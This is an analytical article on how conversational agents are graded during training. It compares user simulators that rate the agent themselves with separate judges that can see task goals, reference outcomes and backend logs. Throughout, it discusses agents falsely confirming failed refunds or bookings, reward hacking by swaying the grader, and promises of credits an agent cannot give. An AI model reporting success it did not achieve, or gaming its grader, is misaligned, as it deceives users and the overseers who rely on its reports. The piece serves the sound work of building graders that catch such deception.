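# Separating the simulated user from a privileged judge of success

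## Who talks, who grades and what each can see

A conversational agent is a language model that talks with a person and often acts for them, using tools that look up an order, rebook a flight or issue a refund. Developers need thousands of conversations to train and test such an agent, and conversations with real customers are slow to collect and expensive to repeat. Many developers therefore use a second language model, called the user simulator, to play the customer. It receives a short description of a person and a problem, and writes that person's side of the conversation.

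Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that simulators both produce the user's turns and evaluate the agent. The simulator can rate the agent it has just talked to, or a separate grader can read the finished conversation, possibly with information that no customer would have. A wrong grade in a test misleads the developer about the agent, but one in training does more harm because the agent's later behavior depends on the grades.

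### One episode, from task to reward

An episode is one complete conversation and its grade. It begins when the software draws a task from a pool. The task includes a written statement of what the customer wants, which the software gives to the simulator but not to the agent. The simulator opens with a request and reveals the details as the conversation goes on. In *GAUGE*, an Amazon study of how developers grade customer-service agents, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) told their simulator to write one message at a time, reveal information gradually and never invent facts missing from the task.

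At each turn the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool. A tool call runs code against stored data, such as a table of orders, and returns the result to the agent. The exchange continues until the simulator emits a stop signal (a fixed marker that the software recognises) or the conversation reaches a turn limit. In tests by Bodhwani and colleagues, conversations averaged 31 messages, 8.6 tool calls and 7.6 user turns. After the conversation ends, a grader assigns the episode a reward, which in the simplest designs is 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

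Reinforcement learning uses that number to adjust the agent's parameters so that behavior that earned a high reward becomes more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the agent attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Each attempt i then gets an "advantage", Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. If two attempts out of eight earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

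*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this loop with 165 retail and airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o played the customer. In each pass through the tasks, the agent attempted every task eight times, with at most 30 turns per conversation, and earned a reward of 1 only if it completed the task. Training took 25 passes, or roughly 33,000 conversations. The software left the customer's messages and the tool results out of the update, so the agent learned only from its own messages and tool calls. *MIMESIS* (2026) follows the same rule. In both papers, the simulator stays fixed while the agent trains.

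### The goal, the outcome and the log

What a grader can detect depends on which of three items it can see. The hidden goal is the written statement of what the simulated user wants, which the agent has to discover by asking. The reference outcome is the result that counts as correct, which the task's author fixes before any conversation starts. It might be a database in which one order has the status "return requested" and nothing else has changed. The backend log records tool calls, their results and the changes to stored data. For a language model, seeing one of these items means having it in the input text.

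A transcript-only judge is a separate model that grades the conversation using only information the user had. A privileged judge is a separate model or program that also sees at least one of the three items.

| | Agent | User simulator | Transcript-only judge | Privileged judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually; a program may check only the data |
| Hidden goal | No | Yes | No, except what the user mentions | Often |
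| Reference outcome | No | No | No | Often |
| Backend log | Its own calls and their results | No | No | Often |

The goal is hidden only from the agent. The simulated user has it from the start, so a judge given only the goal knows little more than the user does. The two bottom rows show what the user does not know. The agent can see part of the log that the user cannot, which makes a false report possible.

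Some simulated users can observe part of the environment directly. In the telecom setting of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer has 30 tools of its own on a mock phone. It can check the status bar or switch off airplane mode, and it can find out that a repair has failed. In the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, the customer has no tools and learns of the agent's actions only from what the agent writes.

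### A failed refund and a forbidden one

Two invented cases show how the graders can reach different verdicts. In the failed refund case, a customer asks for money back on a card and is entitled to it. The agent calls the refund tool, which returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that the refund is done. The customer says thanks and leaves.

A self-judging simulator, whose own rating or declaration of satisfaction is the reward, would probably rate this agent highly, since it asked for a refund and received a polite confirmation of one. A more faithful simulation would not help, because a real customer would make the same mistake and discover the failure on a card statement well after rating the agent. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to assess each agent message with a private first-person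 thought and a score from 1 to 5. They deliberately restricted the thoughts to what a user could observe, which excludes the error message.

The transcript-only judge has the same evidence and would probably pass the agent too. It might mark down a confirmation that lacks an amount or a date, but a false confirmation can match a true one word for word. A privileged judge would probably fail the agent, because the log contains the error and the stored data contain no refund.

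A privileged judge is less certain to catch a failure if it is a language model than if it is a program. Bodhwani and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a customer wanted all pending t-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, v-neck, polyester. The agent reported that both modifications had gone through, although it had left one pending order unchanged. Of its 13 tool calls, 12 were correct. A judge that read only the spoken turns gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and a panel of three people gave it 5.5. A judge that also read the tool calls and the customer's goal still gave it 7. Only the automatic check of the outcome gave it zero. The failed refund leaves an error in the log for a judge to find, but a forgotten order leaves nothing there. The judge would have to notice that a change is missing, so the reference outcome should be used to catch this kind of failure.

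Under GRPO, a false pass, meaning a failed episode that the grader marks as a success, could teach an agent to report bookings and refunds that never went through. Suppose the refund tool fails in all eight attempts, the agent admits this seven times and claims success once, and the simulator rewards only the claim. The false claim then has an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest answer about −0.38. A program that checks only the stored data gives all eight attempts a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the check neither encourages nor discourages the false claim. To favour the honest answers, a grader has to compare the log with what the agent told the customer.

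In the forbidden refund case, a customer demands a refund that the shop's policy does not allow, and the agent rightly refuses. A self-judging simulator would probably give a low score, because its goal was to get a refund and it didn't get one. A courteous refusal might still earn a decent score, since Zhou and colleagues found that language models rated the quality of interactions more generously than people did. But GRPO compares attempts within a group, and an attempt in which the agent gave way would presumably score higher than any refusal, even a courteous one.

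The transcript-only judge could pass or fail the agent, because it cannot distinguish an honest refusal that cites a policy from an invented excuse unless the policy is in its input. The privileged judge has the reference outcome, an order with no refund, so it can easily determine that the agent passes.

The forbidden refund task is too easy to pass if the judge is a program that compares databases, because an agent that misunderstood the request and did nothing would leave the same data behind as one that correctly refused. Yao and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring, in some tasks, that the agent's messages contain particular facts, but Zhao and colleagues removed that requirement for training because they found that it interfered with learning correct tool use. A reward of 1 or 0 also can't distinguish granting a request from properly declining it. When Zhou and colleagues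 asked human participants whether the agent had succeeded, they offered five answers, one of which was that policy ruled out the request and the agent had correctly explained this. A self-judging simulator with that answer available might handle the forbidden refund reasonably well, though it would have to rely on the agent's account of the policy.

### Separation and privilege

Replacing a self-judging simulator with a privileged judge makes two changes. A different model does the grading (separation), and that model has more information than the simulated user (privilege). In the failed refund case, all the benefit comes from privilege, because a separate judge without the log would make the same mistake as the simulator. Separation could still help in other ways, for instance because the grader would no longer be a model instructed to act as an impatient or trusting customer.

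There is some evidence that what a judge sees matters more than which judge is used. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only the material given to a judge on seven public benchmarks. They found that this mattered more than the choice among three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. They tested tasks such as instruction following and question answering, which are quite different from a dispute over a refund.

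Bodhwani and colleagues come closer by comparing a judge that saw only the spoken turns with one that also saw the tool calls and the goal. In their main set of customer-service conversations, 40.2% failed the task. The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations the first judge rated as satisfying and 20.0% among those the second judge approved. Some of that difference may come from the judges' instructions, since the first had to report how the conversation felt and the second had to put policy and task resolution first.

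The same experiment is a rough test of privilege without separation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and, under different instructions, served as one of four judges with access to the tool calls and the goal. Its ranking of 25 agents had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking by actual task success, and the correlations for the four judges ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. Using one model in both roles did not visibly harm the ranking. However, training uses the grades of single episodes, and a judge can rank agents well while still grading many episodes wrongly.

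| | Grader knows no more than the user | Grader knows more than the user |
|---|---|---|
| Same model plays the user and grades | Self-judging simulator, as in Naous and colleagues: it reports the customer's experience and misses whatever the customer would miss. | The simulator's model also grades with the log or reference outcome in its input: it can catch the failed refund, provided that this information stays out of the user's turns. |
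| Different model or a program grades | Transcript-only judge: it stands outside the customer's role but still has to believe a fluent false confirmation. | Privileged judge: it can check the agent's claims against the record, and its grade is only as good as the record and its reading of it. |

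## The case for letting the simulated user judge

Customers are much less likely to be wrong about whether an answer satisfied them than about whether it was correct. Anyone else has to infer their satisfaction from what they write. If training aims to satisfy users, it seems natural to have the user's side of the conversation give the rating. Naous and colleagues at Google Research and Georgia Tech argue that external judges may correlate poorly with this first-person assessment, which users often don't share. They add that a simulator can rate the agent during the conversation, so no second model is needed.

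An invented example in the labelling instructions shows a user who doesn't voice a complaint. The user asks for a script that uses the program awk and gets one that uses a different program. The user replies "ok that works" and asks how to run the script every night, but privately notes that the agent ignored the instruction. The example gives the agent 3 out of 5. A judge that took the reply at face value would rate the agent too highly, and a judge that checked the instruction strictly might fail it.

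Open complaints and thanks seem to be rare in real conversations. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify 238,636 user turns from logs of people talking to ChatGPT. It labelled 14.15% as critical and 1.26% as praise. The other 84.59% did not openly judge the previous reply. *MIMESIS* has more direct evidence, from 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. GPT-5.6 searched these conversations for behavior that makes a user hard to serve. The most common kind, with 285 instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated.

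However, this argument is a reason to defer to a real person. A simulator's rating is a prediction of how a person would have felt, and it deserves the same deference only if the prediction is good. Whether a simulator predicts satisfaction better than an outside judge is an empirical question.

### A rating before every message

The private thought and score that Naous and colleagues' simulators produce are part of what the researchers call a latent evaluation state. The simulator writes this before each user message, and it has five components:

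- a first-person thought about whether the agent's reply met the user's expectations
- a verdict on whether the agent followed the instruction: yes, no or partially
- a rating from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (flawless)
- the user's reaction: critique, praise or neutral
- a summary of the feedback in two to five words, such as "Missing JSON format", which stays empty if the reaction is neutral.

The simulator generates the user's state, including the rating, before the message. If c is the conversation so far, z the state and u the next message, the model factors as P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) · P(u | z, c). The message therefore depends on the rating. A simulator that has just written "2" and "critique" will probably complain, so its rating and behavior should be consistent. With a separate judge, the user's next message isn't conditioned on the rating.

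The training data was 129,897 conversations filtered from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The logs contain no thoughts or ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied them. It read each conversation up to and including the user's next message and inferred what the user was thinking just before typing it. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to produce the state and the message without seeing that message first.

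This weakens the argument from first-person authority, because the "first-person" ratings began as an outside model's reading of the user. Gemini had an advantage over an ordinary judge because it could see how the user reacted. But the reaction was neutral in the large majority of turns, and the labels for those turns must rest mostly on Gemini's own opinion of the reply. *MIMESIS* uses more direct evidence by fine-tuning its simulator on thoughts that people themselves reported, although it has far fewer of them.

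The trained simulators also objected less often than real users. On 4,000 held-out conversations, the 12B simulator objected in 60.26% of the turns where the real user had objected, and the 27B simulator in 56.04%. When they did object, the real user had too over 92% of the time. Versions trained without latent states matched slightly more of the real users' objections, at 61.81% and 61.13%. Naous and colleagues suggest that writing a thought first makes the simulator more cautious about criticising.

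### How well the ratings match people's

Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with real ones using SimulatorArena, a set of 909 conversations in which people worked with an agent on a document or a mathematics problem and then rated it. The simulators read each conversation and rated every agent turn. The researchers averaged these ratings for each conversation and computed the Spearman correlation between the averages and the people's ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

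| Simulator size | Prompted to play a user | Trained with latent evaluation states |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 12B | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27B | 0.343 | 0.383 |

Training helped the two smaller simulators by a statistically significant margin. At 27B the difference was not significant, and on the mathematics conversations alone the prompted model did slightly better (0.421 against 0.390). The trained simulators also did not improve with size. A correlation of 0.4 means the simulator's ordering accounts for about 16% of the variation in the human ordering, so even the best of these simulators is a weak substitute for the person.

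It is unclear how damaging this is, because a model that rates the conversations from the outside might have done worse, and the comparison doesn't include one. The results only compare one kind of simulated user with another, so they don't test the plausible claim that outside judges misread users.

### Training an agent on the simulator's own ratings

Naous and colleagues then used the ratings to train a small agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They drew 100,000 tasks from a larger version of WildChat. Each practice conversation began with a real user's first message, and a 4B simulator wrote up to two more. The reward was the average rating of the agent's replies, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each task. The ratings came from the simulator in some runs and, in others, from an external judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which rated each reply given the conversation so far.

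The final test was WildBenchV2, which has 1,024 tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which requirements the agent's answers met. Before training, the agent met 28.78% of the requirements. The table gives the results after training, with computation in FLOPs (floating-point arithmetic operations).

| Simulator | Source of the ratings | Computation (FLOPs) | Requirements met (%) |
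|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | External judge | 5.26 × 10¹⁹ | 39.79 ± 0.70 |
| Prompted | Simulator | 2.10 × 10¹⁹ | 40.52 ± 0.24 |
| Trained, messages only | External judge | 5.29 × 10¹⁹ | 40.59 ± 0.19 |
| Trained, latent states | External judge | 5.48 × 10¹⁹ | 41.08 ± 0.97 |
| Trained, latent states | Simulator | 2.45 × 10¹⁹ | 41.44 ± 0.63 |

All five agents gained between 11 and 13 points, and the choice of grader made little difference. With the latent-state simulator, the agent trained on the simulator's own ratings finished 0.36 points ahead of the one trained on the judge's, which is less than either standard deviation. Those deviations come from sampling each trained agent's answers three times and don't include variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger and the two agents are best treated as tied.

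The self-judging simulator's tie is still a good result because it used less than half the computation. With the latent-state simulator, the external judge added about 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, more than everything else in the run. Much of the saving is possible without specially training the simulator. A prompted simulator that also rated the agent reached 40.52% with the least computation of all.

The compute a developer would save elsewhere depends on the judge. This one was 3.5 times the size of the simulator and rated every turn. If it had graded each conversation once, and if its compute scales with the number of calls, the total would have been roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹. A smaller judge seems risky, because the agents reached only 32.51% and 34.82% with a 3B judge. A program that compares two databases uses almost no compute, so the compute argument has little force for bookings and refunds and matters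 most where only a language model can do the grading.

The experiment tests separating the judge from the simulated user, but not giving the judge privileged information. The external judge received only the conversation, while the simulator also had a short summary of what the user wanted, so if anything the judge had less information than the simulated user. The tasks were open chat, with no orders or stored data against which a better-informed judge could have checked the agent's claims. The researchers also measured success using a separate model with a checklist for each task, which is much closer to a privileged judge than to a satisfied user.

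### When the user's state of mind is the outcome

The case for letting the simulated user judge is stronger when the task is to change how the user thinks or feels. No database records whether that change happened, and a judge with the full log would still have to find out what the user now believes.

Persuasion is the simplest example. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight training environments for conversational agents, including PersuadeGym. In PersuadeGym, the simulated user starts by strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the agent argues against it. After each argument, a single model call produces both the user's reply and the user's position on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". The reward is the number of steps moved toward disagreement, divided by six. An argument that moves the user from "Strongly Agree" to "Neutral"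 gives a reward of 3/6 = 0.5, and one that leaves the user's position unchanged or moves it back toward agreement gives no reward.

The scores are hard to interpret. With GPT-4o as the listener, the 8B agent that did best overall after training scored 0.5317. GPT-4o-mini scored the same, although it had by far the lowest average across the eight environments, and GPT-4o itself scored only 0.3770. There were only 42 test cases, so this may be partly chance. The simulated listener may also give way to arguments that have little to do with an agent's general ability. The reported change of stance is the right measure of whether the user changed their mind, but it doesn't show whether a real listener would have moved as far. An agent can also earn the reward with a false argument.

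*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to emotions. It has 2,222 scenarios, 213 of them for testing. The agent may have to comfort a distressed user, befriend a reserved one, repair trust after its own mistake or hold a boundary under pressure. The simulator keeps two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the state of the relationship. After each agent reply, it writes a brief private explanation, updates both numbers and continues the conversation.

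A fixed formula, rather than the simulator, turns these numbers into a grade. Each scenario has fixed values for the start, a realistic success and a clear failure, which Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed and a second model checked. If the final value x has moved toward success, the score is (x − start) / (success − start). If it has moved toward failure, the score is −(x − start) / (failure − start). Suppose anger starts at 80, with success at 30 and failure at 97. A final value of 55 then scores 0.5, and a final value of 91 scores about −0.65. The final reward is the average of the emotion and relationship scores, which the benchmark's tables multiply by 100.

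Zhu and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison between simulators and people. They had 42 annotators play the simulated users, talk to two anonymous agents side by side and choose the one that handled the situation better. As in self-judging by a simulator, the person who had the conversation also graded it. The resulting ranking of 15 agents, based on 4,416 such contests, had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking by one simulator (Qwen3-Max) and 0.70 with the ranking by another (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), leaving out each simulator's own model. Those exclusions were necessary because each simulator ranked its own model much higher than the other simulator did. Qwen3-Max ranked third when it played the user itself and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max.

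This supports simulated ratings considerably more strongly than the correlations of about 0.4 in SimulatorArena do, but it concerns rankings of whole models, which average over many conversations. The annotators also did not rate the agents that Zhu and colleagues later trained. A score that ranks ordinary agents well could stop doing so once an agent has trained over thousands of conversations to raise it.

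One of their cases resembles the forbidden refund. A customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, despite a 14-day limit. The untrained agent repeats the policy, the customer gets angrier, and the reward is −0.81. The trained agent asks what went wrong, promises to log a request for the missing feature and offers a credit for the wasted time. The customer calms down, and the reward is +0.38. A self-judging simulator can evidently reward a well-handled refusal, as long as it rates the change in the user's mood rather than whether the user got the refund. But the score depends only on the customer's state, so an agent with no power to issue a credit would score just as high for promising one.

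### Prompts against easy satisfaction

Language models tend to be agreeable when they simulate customers. *MIMESIS* attributes this to their training as helpful assistants, and this tendency is consistent with the generous ratings that Zhou and colleagues found. If a simulated customer forgives the agent after one polite sentence, the agent has little reason to learn anything beyond politeness.

Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the simulator not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly. A generic acknowledgement may move anger or trust by only 1 or 2 points, a reply that addresses the actual concern by 3 to 5, and one that changes the user's stance by 6 to 8. Large improvements normally require several good turns beforehand, and a strategy loses its effect after the second or third use. With at most eight turns, an agent that never gains more than 5 points in a turn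 can move either score by only 40. Qian and colleagues give a milder instruction for persuasion, where the simulated user may yield to compelling evidence but should stay critical and point out fallacies.

Such instructions probably make empty reassurance less likely to be rewarded, but they would not help with the failed refund. Zhu and colleagues did not run an ablation without the instructions, so it is hard to know how much of the good agreement with human judges comes from the instructions.

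### Feedback at every turn

A simulator that rates each reply also tells the agent where a conversation went well or badly. Zhu and colleagues found this very valuable. For each turn they computed a small reward from the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship score. They then adjusted the GRPO advantage of that turn:

Aₜ = A + 15 × (pₜ − mean(p)),

where A is the usual advantage of the whole conversation and pₜ is the reward for turn t. Subtracting the mean makes the adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the total for the conversation. Training with this method raised an 8B agent from −22.4 to +22.4. With only the final reward, the same agent reached −4.9.

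In *UserRL*, Qian and colleagues compared several ways of assigning rewards to turns and concluded instead that treating all turns in a conversation equally was enough. How they scored the whole conversation mattered more. Their best method discounts later rewards, R = Σ 0.8ʲ⁻¹ rⱼ, where rⱼ is the reward at turn j. A reward of 0.5 counts in full in the first turn, but only as 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 in the fourth. For the 8B agent, this raised the average score from 0.5076 with a plain sum to 0.5652.

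The two results may differ because of what the turn rewards measure. In several of Qian and colleagues' environments, a useful question earns nothing until it leads to a correct answer, so the reward for a single turn is a poor guide to that turn's value. Zhu and colleagues' simulator registers a change in mood after every reply. If that explanation is right, turn-by-turn ratings are most useful where each turn directly affects what the developer wants to improve. An external judge could also supply these ratings, but it would need a separate call for every turn.

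An agent trained this way might learn to please one particular simulator. Zhu and colleagues trained with Qwen3-Max as the simulator and tested with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well. The 8B agent kept most of its improvement with the unfamiliar simulator, where its score rose from −23.7 to +16.6. A 32B agent gained 25.3 points with the training simulator but only 13.1 with the other one. Both agents also improved on EQBench3, a social reasoning test with a different format and judge. The agents seem to have learned something general, along with some behavior that Qwen3-Max in particular rates highly.

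Qian and colleagues also report transfer. They trained agents with Qwen3-32B as the user and tested them with GPT-4o as the user, and the trained 4B and 8B agents had higher average scores than untrained GPT-4o. They also replaced the simulated user with people in two guessing games. In one, where the agent has to work out what the user is thinking of, the 8B agent's score rose from 0.5610 with GPT-4o to 0.7805 with people. This test provides little evidence about self-judging, because the users were five doctoral students in computer science who sometimes gave hints, and success meant guessing correctly, not leaving the user satisfied. Unlike PersuadeGym, most environments in *UserRL* reward the agent against something fixed in advance, such as a hidden object or a correct booking.

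### One model with two jobs

If a self-judging simulator plays the customer badly, it may grade badly for the same reason. For example, the hidden goal might be to book an aisle seat, but the simulator loses track of this and requests a window seat. The agent books the window seat, the simulator gives it a good rating, and neither the conversation nor the rating looks odd. A judge with the written goal could catch the mistake.

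A more complete breakdown, such as a simulator refusing to play the customer at all, would be easier to notice but no less harmful. The agent could not find out what the customer wants, and the rating would be meaningless. Having another model grade the episode would not help, because there would be no proper conversation to grade.

*MIMESIS* shows that a simulator can distort the results even when it doesn't grade the conversation. It paired one fixed agent, based on GPT-5.5, with different customers on *τ-bench*, where the benchmark itself checks whether the task succeeded. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people. The rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading commercial models as the customer, and about 15 points below the human figure with two small models that had no training as simulators. Simulators built for the purpose stayed within 10.3 points of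 the human figure. A separate judge removes the simulator's grading errors but doesn't correct how it behaves in conversation, so a developer needs a good simulator under either design.

The two jobs also compete somewhat within one model. Naous and colleagues trained a 12B simulator to write only a rating before each message, without the other four components. Its ratings matched the held-out labels slightly better than the full version's (a correlation of 0.447 against 0.426), but its messages were less like those of real users.

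*MIMESIS* suggests a way to use the simulator's private thoughts in training without basing the grade on them. After a conversation, another model reads the agent's reply and the simulator's thought and next message, then writes a short coaching note on how to improve the reply. The training software computes how likely each token of the original reply is with and without the note in the agent's input. Tokens that the note makes more likely get more weight in an extra training term, and the task reward doesn't change. The agent doesn't see the notes once it is trained.

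The researchers tested the resulting agents in the eight *UserRL* environments with nine simulated users not used in training. The average score was 29.54 without coaching and 31.09 with it. Scores improved with all nine users, by 0.21 to 2.57 points, though a gain of 0.21 is too small to mean much on its own.

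## The case for a separate judge with privileged information

The customer in the failed refund case has good reason to be satisfied but is wrong. Such limits on what a user can know support giving the judge privileged information. An agent can also influence its grader, which supports moving the grading from the simulated user to a separate judge.

### What the customer cannot certify

The argument about knowledge has three premises:

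1. The grade should depend on what happened to the order, booking or account, and not only on how the conversation went.
2. The user's only evidence about this is what the agent writes.
3. The agent can write the same message whether or not the action succeeded.

A rating based only on the conversation therefore can't distinguish a successful refund from a failed one, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Making the simulator more suspicious would not help, because it would then mark down true confirmations as well as false ones.

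Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this does to training. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare episodes and training favours the behavior they prefer. In their model, a person sees only an observation o(s) of the true sequence of events s, and forms a belief B(s′ | o(s)) about which sequence s′ took place. If G is the true value of a sequence, training on this feedback maximises its apparent value instead:

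G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over the possible sequences s′.

In the failed refund example, we can use invented values of 1 for a real refund, 0 for an honest admission of failure and −1 for a false confirmation. If the customer assigns probability q to a confirmation being true, they value a real refund and a false confirmation equally, at q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. At q = 0.9 that is 0.8, so the customer rates lying well above admitting the failure, and they rate it higher whenever q is above 0.5.

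Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and an underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), so the apparent value G_obs equals the true value G plus E⁺ minus E⁻. If the behavior with the highest apparent value is not truly the best, it must have more overestimation than the best behavior, less underestimation, or both. They call it deceptive inflation when an agent appears to do better than it does. In one of their examples, an assistant hides the error message from a failed software installation. They call it overjustification when an agent gives up true value to make a good impression, such as when the assistant fills its output with needlessly detailed logs.

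A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would avoid these errors by discounting the agent's confirmations by the right amount. A simulator that stays fixed during training can't do this, because it won't become less trusting if the agent becomes less honest. Lang and colleagues also show that if the training software has a correct model of the person's beliefs, it can sometimes recover the true values from the feedback. In other cases, no amount of feedback resolves the ambiguity. Where the missing information exists, giving it to the grader seems much simpler.

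Customer service is probably harder than the case they analyse. They assume that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions, but a customer-service agent writes most of the customer's evidence itself.

However, the argument doesn't apply to every task. The first premise is doubtful when the task is to comfort or persuade someone. The second is false when users can check the result themselves, as they can on the mock phone in *τ²-Bench*.

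### Why the listener should not hold the reward

The argument about influence would apply even if the simulated user could see everything. If the simulator also does the grading, the model that sets the reward reads the agent's messages. The agent can then raise its reward either by doing the task or by writing messages that lead to more generous grading. It can also adjust its approach within a conversation, because it sees how the simulator responds to one message before writing the next. If a separate judge sets the reward, the agent has less to gain from influencing the simulated user.

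A separate judge model is still vulnerable because it usually reads the agent's messages too. The agent can't see the judge's reactions during the conversation, but over thousands of graded training episodes it could still learn phrases that raise its scores. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, a system from Baidu and Tsinghua University for generating training tasks, treat this as a reason to avoid model judges. They warn that agents may learn to hold convincing conversations without reliably making the right changes to the data, though they base this claim on earlier work.

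A program that only compares databases doesn't read the messages, so they can't persuade it, but it also can't detect a lie in them.

### The design as an algorithm

Both arguments lead to roughly the same procedure. In the forbidden refund case, suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the customer bought headphones 45 days ago.

1. Write the task record. It contains the starting database, the shop's policy, the customer's identity and request, and the correct outcome. Here the correct outcome is that the agent issues no refund and gives the 30-day limit as the reason.
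2. Check the record by running the correct actions from the starting database and confirming that they produce the expected final database.
3. Split the record into three views. The simulator gets the customer's identity, the request and the facts that a customer would know. The agent gets the policy and the tools. The judge gets the whole record.
4. Run the conversation.
5. Freeze the evidence by saving the transcript, every tool call with its result, and the final database.
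6. Grade the frozen evidence against the record.
7. Discard the simulator's opinion. Its stop signal ends the episode, but neither the signal nor any expression of satisfaction affects the reward.

If the split in step 3 gives the simulator the correct outcome, the simulated customer may hint at it or give up too easily. If the simulator gets too little information, the agent may fail through no fault of its own. The documentation of Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, recommends giving the simulated caller every fact the agent will ask for, such as a phone number or date of birth. A caller without these facts tends to invent them or stall.

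A developer can still keep the simulator's own assessment for diagnosis. In Pipecat, the simulated caller hangs up by calling a tool and reports its assessment of whether it succeeded, with a reason. The documentation calls this report "advisory". The software records it, but a judge decides the outcome. Episodes in which the caller reports success and the judge disagrees seem a good place to look for false confirmations.

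### What each privilege catches

The hidden goal, the reference outcome and the backend log each help a judge catch different errors. The table shows the likely verdict of a competent judge given only the conversation and the information in the left column.

| Extra information | Failed refund, agent claims success | Forbidden refund, agent refuses | Forbidden refund, agent gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
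| Hidden goal | Pass (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |
| Reference outcome | Pass (wrong) | Pass (right) | Fail (right) |
| Backend log | Fail (right) | Uncertain | Pass (wrong) |
| Reference outcome and backend log | Fail (right) | Pass (right) | Fail (right) |

Knowing the hidden goal helps a judge when the agent solves the wrong problem, such as when the simulator asked for the wrong seat. It doesn't help with the failed refund, because the customer wanted a refund and the agent reports one. With the forbidden refund, it could be worse than having no privileged information, because a judge that knows only that the customer wanted the money has a reason to fail an agent for correctly refusing.

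The reference outcome specifies what should have happened, but not what did. This is enough to judge the forbidden refund case if the agent openly grants or refuses the request. In the failed refund case, however, the expected outcome is a refund and the agent's message matches it, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the failure.

The log exposes a failed tool call, but a forbidden refund that went through looks like good service there. To detect the violation, the judge also needs the policy or the reference outcome.

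Even a judge with privileged information can be unfair to an honest agent. If the judge's record lists a refund as the expected outcome and the refund tool breaks, an agent that admits the failure fails the task along with one that lies about it. A developer who wants to test honesty should therefore make the broken tool part of the task. The expected outcome would then be an unchanged order and a message telling the customer that the refund didn't go through. If the tool broke by accident, the episode should probably not count. Pipecat, for example, reports failures of its own software as errors and leaves them out of the pass rate.

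### Programs that compare outcomes

*τ-bench* established much of this design in 2024. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customer from a written instruction. At the end of each conversation, a program computed the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is 0 otherwise. The program multiplies them, so the agent has to meet both conditions.

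In one retail task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The correct action is to return the bottle and change nothing else, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns only the bottle but doesn't mention 41.64 has r_action = 1 and r_output = 0, so its reward is 0. Agents can otherwise word their messages and look up information as they like.

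This only works if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't specify a payment method, the simulator might choose a different one in each run, and the program would mark some agents as failing even though they did what the customer asked. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times, inspected the ones on which the agent rarely or never succeeded, and revised their instructions to remove such ambiguities.

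They acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough to show success. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that follows it. The check on messages is also crude. It looks for a string of characters, so an agent that quoted $41.64 as a fee would presumably pass.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released *τ²-Bench* in June 2025 and *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. Barres and colleagues expanded the grading in *τ²-Bench*, where a task can use any combination of five checks:

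- whether the final database matches the expected one
- whether the agent communicated the required information
- whether particular conditions hold at the end, such as the phone having service
- whether a statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"
- whether every expected tool call took place.

The telecom tasks use only the conditions on the final state, which software can generate and test automatically. The software creates a fault, for example by switching on airplane mode, and stores the action that repairs it. It then combines several faults into a task and confirms that the conditions hold after all the repairs but not before. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way from 15 groups of faults.

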